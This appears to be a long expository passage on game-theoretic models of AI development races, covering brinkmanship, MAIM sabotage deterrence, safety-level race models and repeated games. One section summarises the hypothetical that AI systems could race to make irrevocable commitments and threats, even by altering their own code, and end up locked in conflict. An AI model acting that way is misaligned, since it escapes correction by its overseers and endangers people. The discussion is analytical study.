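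Using a shared risk to put pressure on a rival in this way is called brinkmanship. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, model the Cuban missile crisis as a dynamic game of Chicken in which both sides practise it. The AI equivalent might be a government that builds up a crash programme "in reserve" but cannot be sure it can restrain the officials and contractors who want to use it. Such a government would only have to convince its rival that it might lose control of its own policy, and would not need to bluff about its intentions.

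### When both commit at once

Schelling also described how the advice to commit first can fail. If two people bargain by letter and each is bound by their own letter once they sign it, both may sign before either letter arrives and end up bound to incompatible demands. He added that a bargainer who cannot receive messages has an advantage if the other side knows this, because that bargainer cannot be deterred by learning that a rival has already committed.

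A commitment that the rival does not see in time is just a decision to race in the one-shot game. If both developers would otherwise hold back, committing benefits a developer only when the probability that its rival has already made an unseen commitment is below 1/3, the figure from the mixed equilibrium. The longer commitments stay hidden, the less useful they are and the more likely it is that both developers will make them.

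*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applied this reasoning to advanced AI systems, with the systems themselves as the players. Agents that choose purely by expected consequences, giving no weight to how a situation came about, will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and will themselves give in to any credible threat. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the others do, so each agent has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully or learned much about the rest. In one example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying, but with slightly different ideas of what a fair demand is. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and they are locked into war.

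An obvious objection is that intelligent systems would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that the incentive is to commit early, when a system may not yet be wise enough to foresee it. To the objection that people seldom ruin themselves over threats, he answers that a person cannot easily make a lifelong commitment, while an AI system might do so by altering its code. He is not certain that the problem is serious.

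Another reply is to commit to a fair demand and resist unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. Suppose two players are dividing $10 and one demands $6. If the other accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the demand earns a little less on average than the $5 from an even split. In the game of Chicken above, the same policy means racing back with a probability just over 1/6, which is again a threat that leaves something to chance.

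DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that this is enough. The policy protects an agent from a rival that adjusts its demands in response. But the rival has the same reason to ignore the agent's policy as the agent has to ignore the rival's demands. If neither lets its decision depend on the other's, they are back in one-shot Chicken. Each may have made a reasonable bet given what it knew, even if both regret the result. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but thinks the usual arguments for that confidence are too weak. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) expresses such confidence in its title, but a note added soon afterward reports a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining claim is only that the proposed solution could keep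 a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

It may be easier to make a clash less destructive than to prevent it. DiGiovanni's later *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. If they had agreed beforehand to bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but to settle any deadlock by the result of a simulated war, both would be better off without having to agree on what is fair. But making conflict less destructive may encourage higher demands, so each side needs assurance that the other will not bargain harder because of the agreement.

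### The cost of seeming afraid

In Chicken, a player gains by seeming not to care about the worst outcome, which here is mutual racing. Suppose everyone knows that mutual racing would cost developer A 11 and developer B only 5. A's payoff from mutual racing is then −5, and A does better to hold back once it thinks the probability that B will race is above 1/9. B does better to hold back only if it puts the probability of A's racing above 1/3. B can therefore deter A with a much less credible threat than A needs to deter B, and most observers would expect A to give way.

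The mixed equilibrium gives the opposite result. Because A is more afraid, B needs to race just 1/9 of the time to keep A indifferent, while A still races 1/3 of the time. But neither player has a reason of its own to choose exactly those odds, so this is weak evidence about what real developers would do.

In a Stag Hunt, the same admission helps. In the RAND example, a rival that credibly puts the cost of racing at 20 instead of 3 needs far less confidence in the other side's restraint to hold back itself, so its own restraint is easier to count on. Whether a company head who speaks openly about catastrophe reassures competitors or invites them to push ahead therefore depends on what the competitors want and on what the speaker reveals. Admitting fear weakens a developer's position in Chicken, but evidence that frightens both sides may end the game of Chicken. If both come to believe that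 even a single racer does more harm than the racer gains, neither wants to race alone.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set language models against each other in simulated nuclear crises and found that opponents escalated against GPT-5.2 because they expected it not to respond aggressively. The models had nothing real to lose, so the result illustrates how restraint can invite pressure but doesn't measure how strongly this would affect governments.

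### Can AI developers commit?

To commit a developer to racing in the game above, an investment would have to reduce the developer's payoff from holding back against a racing rival from 3 to below 1. Spending on data centres looks like the best candidate because it is large, visible and hard to undo, but money already spent does not in itself make racing more attractive. A data centre does not commit the developer if it can cover its costs by running existing models for customers. Heavy debt that only the profits of a more capable system could repay might do so.

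Public deadlines are weaker commitments. Schelling thought a loud declaration could itself be a commitment if going back on it would mean an intolerable loss of prestige. But a company that releases a model late can usually blame engineering problems, or it can meet the date with a less ambitious model. A deadline is a stronger commitment if other people will enforce it. Schelling's example is union leaders who stir up their members before a wage negotiation, so that the leaders would lose their positions if they settled for less. A chief executive who has promised investors rapid progress may face a similar risk.

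A company can revise its published policy, whether that policy is to race or to hold back. Even the bet that binds Schelling's house buyer can be undone, because the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel it. If a policy involves no outside party, the company can change it without paying anyone. States can commit themselves somewhat more firmly. Schelling notes that American negotiators can hold a firm position when a law limits what they may concede and Congress will not meet in time to change it. But an AI race might unfold over years, which gives legislatures time to change laws. Developers can make it expensive for themselves to slow down, but few can make it impossible, so a rival always has some reason to wait and see whether they mean it.

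### Deterrence by sabotage

A threat to retaliate after losing the race may not deter a rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a state with AGI under its control would dominate its rival in every domain, so the loser would have no credible second strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, therefore propose punishing a state before it wins. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, with methods ranging from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centres. A rival would have a motive for sabotage whether it expected the project to succeed or to go out of control, since either would endanger it. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and call the arrangement potentially stable.

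The threat's credibility depends largely on the risk of war. Suppose B gets 3 if it lets A's project go ahead and 6 if it stops the project without a war, while a war is worth −20. If sabotage leads to war with probability w, its expected payoff is 6(1 − w) − 20w = 6 − 26w. This exceeds 3 only if w is below about 11.5 per cent. Below that figure, B prefers sabotage to letting the project go ahead, so A has good reason to stop. Above it, the two states are in another game of Chicken, with war as the crash, because each would rather give way than fight but does better if the other gives way first.

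*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to expect the risk to rise. It points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening ballistic strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. The plan by Hendrycks and colleagues may contribute to this resistance, because they also want states to protect their models from theft by rogue actors, and some of the same defences would probably keep out a rival's saboteurs.

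*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful. It describes an escalation ladder that runs from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centres and chip supply chains. Stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them, and states could deliberately increase both. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise recommend transparency into data centres, clearly communicated escalation ladders and sites far from cities. Under these arrangements, each state would effectively leave its most valuable machines within its rival's reach. Schelling regarded the nuclear balance as a modern form of hostage exchange, and this would be another, with the advantage of putting mostly hardware at risk rather than people.

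But the states would also have to agree on which actions are prohibited. Schelling observed that a threat deters only if it comes with an implicit promise not to attack a state that complies. Commercial training and a bid for dominance may look alike from outside, and a government that expects sabotage in either case has little reason to slow down. It may also doubt the threat until someone has carried it out. In the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence*, opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and the few threats that worked came mostly from players who had already shown they would follow through. If governments reasoned the same way, a state would have to commit sabotage before it could rely on deterrence, and that first act would also test whether sabotage leads to war.

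### A mediator or a rule for taking turns

Players of Chicken can avoid the crash without threats if an outside signal decides who races. The simplest signal is a public coin toss. If the coin picks A, A races and B holds back, and neither gains by disobeying, since A's payoff would drop from 7 to 6 and B's from 3 to 1. Each player's expected payoff before the toss is 5, the same as in the mixed equilibrium, but without the risk that both race. Taking turns also averages 5 over two rounds, but it is a poor rule for a technology that may have a decisive winner, because the second round might never happen.

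A mediator can do better by keeping some information private. Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, the correlated equilibrium, in 1974. The mediator chooses at random among the three outcomes other than mutual racing, each with probability 1/3, and tells each developer only its own part:

- A developer told to race knows that its rival has been told to hold back. It gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying.
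- A developer told to hold back knows that its rival is equally likely to have been told to race or to hold back. It expects (6 + 3) ÷ 2 = 4.5 by obeying and (7 + 1) ÷ 2 = 4 by disobeying.

Both therefore obey without enforcement, and each expects a payoff of (7 + 6 + 3) ÷ 3 = 5.33. The mediator can raise this to 5.5 by choosing mutual restraint half the time and each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time. If it chose mutual restraint more often, a developer told to hold back would be confident enough of its rival's restraint to race.

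The mediator's choice must stay secret, because if both developers learned that it had chosen mutual restraint, each would race to get 7 instead of 6. Transparency about plans makes restraint easier in a Stag Hunt, but here it would leave only the coin toss. AI developers would also have to trust the mediator, and it is hard to imagine a government accepting an instruction to let a rival win because of a secret lottery. A public rule that compensates the loser, for example with a share of the winner's profits or access to its technology, might be easier to accept.

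### A unilateral pause

In Chicken, if a developer publicly and irrevocably pauses, its rival's best reply is to race. The rival then gets a payoff of 7 and the developer gets 3, the same outcome as if the rival had committed to racing first.

Yielding can still be the right choice, because if the rival is certain to race, pausing gives a developer 3 instead of 1. Pausing also spares the rival the added harm of a second racer, so it may be valuable even when the rival does not follow. But the developer cannot easily use the pause to bargain. "We will pause for as long as you do" contains a threat to race if the rival races, and in Chicken the developer would rather not carry out that threat. The threat is credible only if the developer might resume racing against its own interest, or if the rival is unsure what that interest is.

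The case for pausing first is stronger when a developer is unsure of its rival's preferences. Suppose the developer has Chicken payoffs but does not know whether its rival has them too or has Stag Hunt payoffs and would match whatever the developer does. If the rival would match it with probability h, publicly pausing has an expected payoff of 6h + 3(1 − h), and publicly committing to race has an expected payoff of 1h + 7(1 − h). Pausing is better if h is above 4/9. It is also better against a rival with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, which will race regardless, because the developer gets 3 by pausing and 1 by racing. Committing to race is better only against a rival that fears mutual racing enough to pause.

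## One-shot models in which developers choose how much safety to buy

A developer with a model almost ready for release can choose how long to test it, and may be tempted to drop one month of a six-month test even if it would never drop all six. Several one-shot models therefore let each developer choose its level of safety from a continuous scale. Researchers can use these models to calculate how far competition lowers safety, and how this changes with the size of a developer's lead or with what rivals know about each other.

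### A race decided by capability and risk-taking

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest x − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

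Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Cutting corners on safety can add at most 1 to a team's score, so it seldom changes the winner if capabilities range up to 10, but often does if they range up to 1.

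Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. If one of n teams lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ. Winning instead of losing raises its payoff by s − (1 − e)s = es, so the team gains εes ÷ µ. But it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε ÷ n. The two effects balance when s = µ ÷ (en), and if that comes to more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the enmity is halved to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety and there is no risk of disaster.

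If each team knows only its own capability, the least capable teams take the biggest risks. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team still wins, so the winner takes big risks only if all the teams have low capability.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. When the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning is therefore worth less than s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The second team gives up if es is at most Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ ÷ e and still win. Between bitter enemies (e = 1), a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

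For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first three rows, more information never makes the race safer and usually makes it more dangerous. Under private knowledge, the winner is reckless only if both teams turn out weak, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/µ². Under public knowledge, the winner is reckless whenever the teams are close in capability, and the probability of that falls only roughly in proportion to 1/µ. So when µ doubles from 2 to 4, the risk falls by three-quarters under private knowledge but by less than half under public knowledge. The exception is the last row, where enmity is 0.5. There, a lead of 0.5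 is enough for complete safety, and telling the teams about each other reduces the danger.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. With a µ of 2 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 0 to 60 per cent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 42 to 67 per cent if all capabilities are public. But if each team knows only its own capability and µ is 10, five teams are slightly safer than two, because a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

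### When luck also matters

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the competitor with the lower score a chance of winning. Two states compete for a powerful military technology, and a state whose score is higher by k wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−mk)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 6, a state ahead by 0.1 wins 65 per cent of the time and a state ahead by 0.5 wins 95 per cent of the time. As m grows, even a tiny lead becomes enough to win, and the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the highest score always wins.

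The two papers agree that enmity makes a race more dangerous and that complete ignorance is never riskier than private knowledge. They differ on public knowledge, which Armstrong and colleagues found more dangerous than private knowledge when enmity is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this holds only in decisive races. In their worked example, with a µ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge below a decisiveness of about 6 and riskier above it. As luck matters more, a state that knows its rival is level with it gains less from a small cut in safety, so closely matched rivals quickly become more careful. Even when the better score always wins, private knowledge is hardly safer at those values, since the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* put the risk at about 49 per cent under either kind of knowledge.

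Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with two Cold War races. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without proving it. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly proved that the Soviet Union was a close rival, and after its launch President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite project. In both cases, states sped up as the model predicts, but neither case shows how much safety they gave up. The missile race was also partly a contest to build more missiles, which Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish from a race for a new technology.

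In an extension of the model, the loser can also cause a disaster, for example by running dangerous tests during the race. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. If both states' precautions count equally and enmity is 1, states that know nothing about capabilities choose half as much safety as they do when only the winner's precautions count, unless they would have chosen complete safety anyway.

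### How many companies, and with what resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, apply a similar trade-off to companies. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. If the industry's total resources stay fixed but are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

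If there are more than a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. In an invented example, suppose a safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, and there is a 60 per cent chance of a catastrophe, which is worth −10 to everyone. The winner's expected payoff is 4 − 6 = −2 and a loser's is −6. Every company would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a company that is sure somebody will build it would rather be the winner. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) suggests that this helps explain why some company heads warn about AI while investing heavily in it. A sincere belief that their own company is more careful than the others would explain it equally well.

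The same critical number of companies determines whether limits on computing power make AGI safer. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. In an industry with few companies, it also lowers the risk of doom once AGI arrives, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but in a crowded industry it raises that risk. Restricting chips would therefore delay AGI in either case, but it would make AGI safer only in a crowded industry and more dangerous in one with few companies.

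A company can also make the race safer by committing to caution. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, its competitors should respond by slowing down as well. In Chicken, the best reply to a rival's irrevocable pause is to race, but when companies adjust their safety by degrees, a rival that slows down makes speed less urgent. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same pattern in reverse, with a democracy choosing less safety against a reckless autocracy than against another democracy.

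Economists have not settled how extra competitors affect safety. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and the most reckless one determines which outcomes are stable, but additional competitors reduce recklessness. Whether to recommend merging AI companies therefore depends on which of these models is closer to the real industry.

### Pausing from in front and from behind

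Roussel and colleagues return to two actions, racing and pausing, but keep the element of luck. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap is how far the front-runner leads the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, is 0 if a safe loser does as well as the winner and 1 if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, uses the value of a safe win as its unit.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is the reciprocal of decisiveness, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an m of 10.

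Racing lowers safety from 1 to 0.85. Let L be a state's chance of losing if both go at the same pace. If its rival pauses, the state should pause too when C is at least (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15 ÷ σ)) × L − 1. If its rival races, the state should pause when C is at least (0.85W ÷ 0.15) × (exp(0.15 ÷ σ) − 1) × L − 1. Both thresholds rise with L, so the further behind a state is, the worse a catastrophe must be before the state will pause.

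With a W of 1 and a σ of 0.1, the thresholds are:

| Front-runner's chance of winning at equal pace | Front-runner pauses if laggard pauses | Front-runner pauses if laggard races | Laggard pauses if front-runner pauses | Laggard pauses if front-runner races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 88% | Any cost | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| 95% | Any cost | Any cost | 3.9 | 17.8 |

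The laggard is the obstacle to a mutual pause. If a state races while its rival pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 per cent when the two are equal, and from 12 to 38 per cent when it is far behind. The distant laggard more than triples its chance, and it adds little risk of catastrophe because it will probably still lose. A mutual pause therefore becomes an equilibrium at a cost of 1.6 between equals, but not until the cost reaches 2.8 when one state would win 73 per cent of the time.

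But equally matched developers need more trust, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium between them until the cost reaches 8.9. When one developer is the 73 per cent front-runner, mutual racing stops being an equilibrium at 4.3, because the front-runner then pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard pauses too. Greater uncertainty also helps. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for equally matched developers from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. This agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues, who find that less decisive races are usually safer.

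The word "pause" is misleading in this model because when both states pause, one of them still wins, and does so with complete safety. A front-runner with a 95 per cent chance of winning keeps that chance by pausing, so it is always willing to pause. Under a real moratorium, nobody would build superintelligence. The front-runner would give up an almost certain victory, so it would presumably need to fear catastrophe much more before it agreed.

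Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, consider an agreement to call the race off. They wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched recent American ones, and many Americans took the release as a reason to race harder. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, might reasonably run, but two runners who are both at the starting line should agree to cancel the race.

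If winning is worth 10, losing −20 and cancelling 0, racing is better than cancelling only for a state with more than a two-thirds chance of winning. A strong front-runner would therefore refuse to cancel. Two evenly matched states would both agree to cancel, and would be even more willing to do so if they disliked risk.

A close race makes both sides prefer cancelling to racing, but it also makes a small secret cut in safety more likely to decide the winner. Goldstein and Salib's example contains only the first effect because their runners can cancel jointly. This is why it seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, for whom a close race between known rivals is the most dangerous kind. If each runner chose separately in a one-shot game, both would run. Goldstein and Salib recognise that each country would worry about the other racing in secret, and they propose a joint US-Chinese laboratory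 at the frontier, with equal control, to reduce the temptation to do so.

They also consider a race with momentum, in which each step ahead is worth more than the last. They argue that extra investment gains little near a tie, partly because the opponent can match it. That part of the argument applies only if the opponent can see the investment and respond, which a one-shot game does not allow.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

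Askell and colleagues approach a single choice more informally. They list five factors that make companies more likely to develop AI responsibly in the expectation that others will do the same. In the notation used earlier for two-action games, with p as a company's confidence that its rival will hold back, the factors are:

| Factor | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | Each expects the other to reciprocate | Raises p |
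| Shared Upside | Mutual cooperation brings large gains | Raises R |
| Low Exposure | Cooperating alone costs little | Raises S |
| Low Advantage | Exploiting a cooperative rival gains little | Lowers T |
| Shared Downside | Mutual defection costs both a lot | Lowers P |

A company should hold back if p(R − T) + (1 − p)(S − P) is positive, where p is its confidence that its rival will hold back. In the earlier Stag Hunt, with T, R, P and S of 5, 6, 3 and 1, p must be above two-thirds. Changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the direction the table shows lowers this threshold to one-half.

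The factors don't always work together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 7, 6, 5 and 3, no amount of trust is enough to make a company hold back, because T is greater than R. Increasing the Shared Downside so that P falls from 5 to 1 turns the game into Chicken. A company then holds back only if it thinks its rival is fairly likely to race, so trusting its rival more would make it race. Trust helps only once T is smaller than R, which suggests starting with Low Advantage or Shared Upside.

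All three of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, which proposed that companies build trust by disclosing what they spend on safety, publicly committing to a high standard and jointly developing safety benchmarks. In a one-shot game, these measures can only change what a company expects before it chooses.

### Advice for a race without replies

Armstrong and colleagues recommend steering research towards approaches in which cutting corners brings little advantage. They also want rivals to reduce enmity by sharing technology or merging projects. They do not discuss the risk that a merger between the second and third teams may bring them level with the leader, which is the most dangerous position when rivals know each other's capabilities.

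Emery-Xu and colleagues favour offering technology or payments to weak laggards so that they stay out of the race. They also warn against hype, because a state that believes small leads will be decisive has more reason to cut corners on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer sometimes improves outcomes.

These models are a poor guide to whether developers should let others inspect their safety work. Players have information about capability before they choose how much safety to buy, but they never see how much a rival has chosen, so they cannot make their own choice depend on it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information plays a different role when states can make agreements and respond to each other's behaviour.

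Armstrong and colleagues describe their equilibrium as the end of a ratchet, in which each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others. The model has no such rounds, and letting teams respond to each other could also stop the ratchet. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1 do not know their capabilities and have both chosen complete safety. Each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one secretly cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its expected payoff to about 0.54. If its rival could see the cut and match it before the race ended, the first team's chance of winning would return to 50 per cent and its expected payoff would fall to 0.45, so it would do better to keep complete safety.

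## Repeated races and the problem that the race may end

A developer gains little by cutting its safety work if its rival finds out and does the same before the race ends. In a repeated game, the prospect of this response can restrain both developers. Whether it prevents a race depends on how much they value later rounds, what they can observe, and how likely another round is.

### How the threat of racing sustains restraint

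In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T, R, P and S of 7, 6, 5 and 3, both developers race if they play once. If they play indefinitely, both can use grim trigger, which means holding back until the other races once and then racing forever. While both hold back, each gets 6 per round. A developer that races gets 7 once and 5 from then on, so it gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, those losses are worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ ÷ (1 − δ). They at least equal the gain if δ is at least 1/2. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R) ÷ (T − P).

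A discount factor of 1/2 is a low threshold. A developer that values next year as highly as this year meets it even if it sees a 50 per cent chance each year that the race will be over by the next. The threat is also credible, because once both developers are racing, neither gains by holding back alone. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) generalises this result, showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than they would get in some Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, by threatening to return to that equilibrium permanently.

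The punishment can be temporary. If both developers race for three rounds after a violation and then return to restraint, a discount factor of 0.54 is enough to deter violations. Two rounds of racing require a discount factor of 0.62, and one round deters only a developer that values future payoffs as much as present ones.

Tit-for-tat, a more forgiving strategy, holds back in the first round and then copies the other developer's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players with a discount factor of at least 1/2 are in a Nash equilibrium, but the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect. Suppose B races once. In the next round A races while B, copying A's earlier restraint, holds back, and the two then swap roles indefinitely. Each alternates between payoffs of 7 and 3, an average of 5. If A did not retaliate, both would return to 6. Any developer with a discount factor above 1/3 would prefer not to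 retaliate, so its rival has some reason to doubt that it will.

Friedman's result is one version of what game theorists call the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a stronger version for two players. If the players are patient, any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce is possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff its rival can force on it. In this Prisoner's Dilemma that lowest payoff is 5, because a developer can always get at least 5 by racing.

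Mutual restraint gives each developer more than the floor of 5, but so do many other arrangements. For example, A could race alone in one round out of every four, with both holding back in the other three. A would then average 6.25 and B would average 5.25, which B would accept because the alternative is 5. Permanent racing is also an equilibrium. The folk theorem therefore shows that patient rivals can sustain restraint, but it gives no reason to expect that they will, and rivals who try may disagree about which arrangement to choose.

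### Repeated Chicken and the value of never yielding

In Chicken, with payoffs of 7, 6, 3 and 1, the developers can punish a violation by switching to an equilibrium in which the offender holds back for ever while the other developer races. The offender gains 1 in the round when it cheats and loses 3 in every later round, so a discount factor of 1/4 is enough to deter it. Endless mutual racing would not be a credible punishment, because each developer would do better to give way.

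Fudenberg and Maskin use a different kind of punishment in their proof. Both players punish each other as harshly as they can for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the agreement. If either fails to carry out the punishment, it starts again. In Chicken, the punishment could be a single round of mutual racing. Losing 5 in the next round deters a violator with a discount factor of 1/5. But the developers must also be willing to race in the punishment round, when either could get 3 instead of 1 by giving way. That requires a discount factor of at least 2/5, because a developer that gave way would lose 5 in the following round, when the punishment started again.

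| Game | What follows a violation | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both race for ever | 0.50 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both race for three rounds | 0.54 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both race for two rounds | 0.62 |
| Chicken | The offender holds back for ever while the other races | 0.25 |
| Chicken | The offender holds back for one round while the other races | 0.33 |
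| Chicken | Both race for one round | 0.40 |

In the last row, a round of mutual racing is a setback from which both developers recover. But if such a round could cause a catastrophe, using it to enforce an agreement meant to prevent one could defeat the agreement's purpose.

These thresholds make restraint look easier in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but repetition creates a reason to race that a single round of Chicken lacks. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argues that repetition helps cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt but may harm it in Chicken. A driver who refuses to swerve in one round may persuade the other to swerve in later rounds.

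The incentive to keep racing can be large. Suppose A expects to yield and receive 3 a round, but believes that B would yield permanently after n rounds of mutual racing. Racing gives A 1 a round for n rounds and 7 a round afterwards, which is at least as good as 3 a round forever if δⁿ is at least 1/3. A would race for up to one round with a discount factor of 0.5, and up to ten with a discount factor of 0.9. B may be making the same calculation, in which case neither yields when the other expects it to. Patience can therefore make a long and dangerous contest worthwhile, although it supports restraint in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

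A developer that already gets 6 from mutual restraint has less to gain from a fight. It would fight only if δⁿ were at least 5/6, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it would accept only one round of mutual racing to win the upper hand. Mutual restraint is therefore much more stable once it is in place than when the two sides are still trying to agree on it.

Oye thinks that tit-for-tat can offset the harm from reputation, because a rival has less to gain from being stubborn if it expects the other developer to respond to racing by racing. But the policy is hard to recognise, because a developer that is retaliating and one that has resolved never to yield both race. A rival can tell them apart only by holding back and seeing whether the other developer does the same.

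### A known last round

Grim trigger works because there is always a later round in which to punish. Suppose instead that two developers know they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times. In round ten, nothing they do can affect the future, so both race. In round nine, each knows that the other will race in round ten whatever happens, so there is no reward for holding back and both race. The same argument applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the general theorem that if the one-shot game has only one Nash equilibrium, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of a finite repetition is to play it in every round.

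Chicken and the Stag Hunt have several equilibria, so the theorem does not apply to them. In a Stag Hunt, both developers can hold back in every round, including the last. In Chicken, they can use the last round to reward earlier restraint. Suppose they play twice and agree to hold back in the first round, then toss a coin in the second to decide who races. If one of them races in the first round, it must yield in the second. Cheating gains 1 in the first round and lowers the cheater's expected payoff in the second from 5 to 3, so a discount factor of 1/2 is enough to sustain restraint in the first round.

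A known last round can also prevent a firm from building a reputation for toughness. *Reputation and Repeated Games* considers a chain store that faces a new competitor in each of 20 markets, one after another. The store would like to fight the early entrants at a loss to deter the later ones. But in the last market it has no later entrants to deter, so it shares the market. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the nineteenth market would deter nobody. The same reasoning applies to each earlier market, so the store never fights.

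Few people believe that real rivals behave like this. Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge that experience and experiments suggest cooperation is likely when the number of rounds is large but finite. One explanation is that players are not quite sure what their rivals are like. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) shows that reputation can matter again in the chain-store game if entrants cannot rule out a "hotheaded" owner who enjoys fighting. A rational owner may then fight early on to be taken for a hothead.

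A similar doubt can restore restraint in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose there is a probability ε that the rival is stubborn and will follow grim trigger until the end, even against its own interest. With N rounds left and no discounting, a developer that races now gets at most 7 + 5(N − 1). If it holds back and follows grim trigger, it gets 6N against a stubborn rival and at least 3 + 5(N − 1) against any other. Holding back is better if ε(N + 2) is more than 4. Restraint is therefore worthwhile with more than 38 rounds left if the chance of a stubborn rival is 10 per cent, and with more than 78 rounds left if the chance is 5 per cent.

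These figures are cautious because they assume an ordinary rival would race at once, so fewer rounds may be enough. They still suggest that a slight doubt does not help much in a short race. The effect of doubt also depends on the kind of irrationality players suspect. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that in two-player games, an arbitrarily small doubt can support almost any outcome the folk theorem allows, given a suitable choice of "crazy" type. A suspicion that the rival will retaliate to the end supports restraint, but other suspicions might not.

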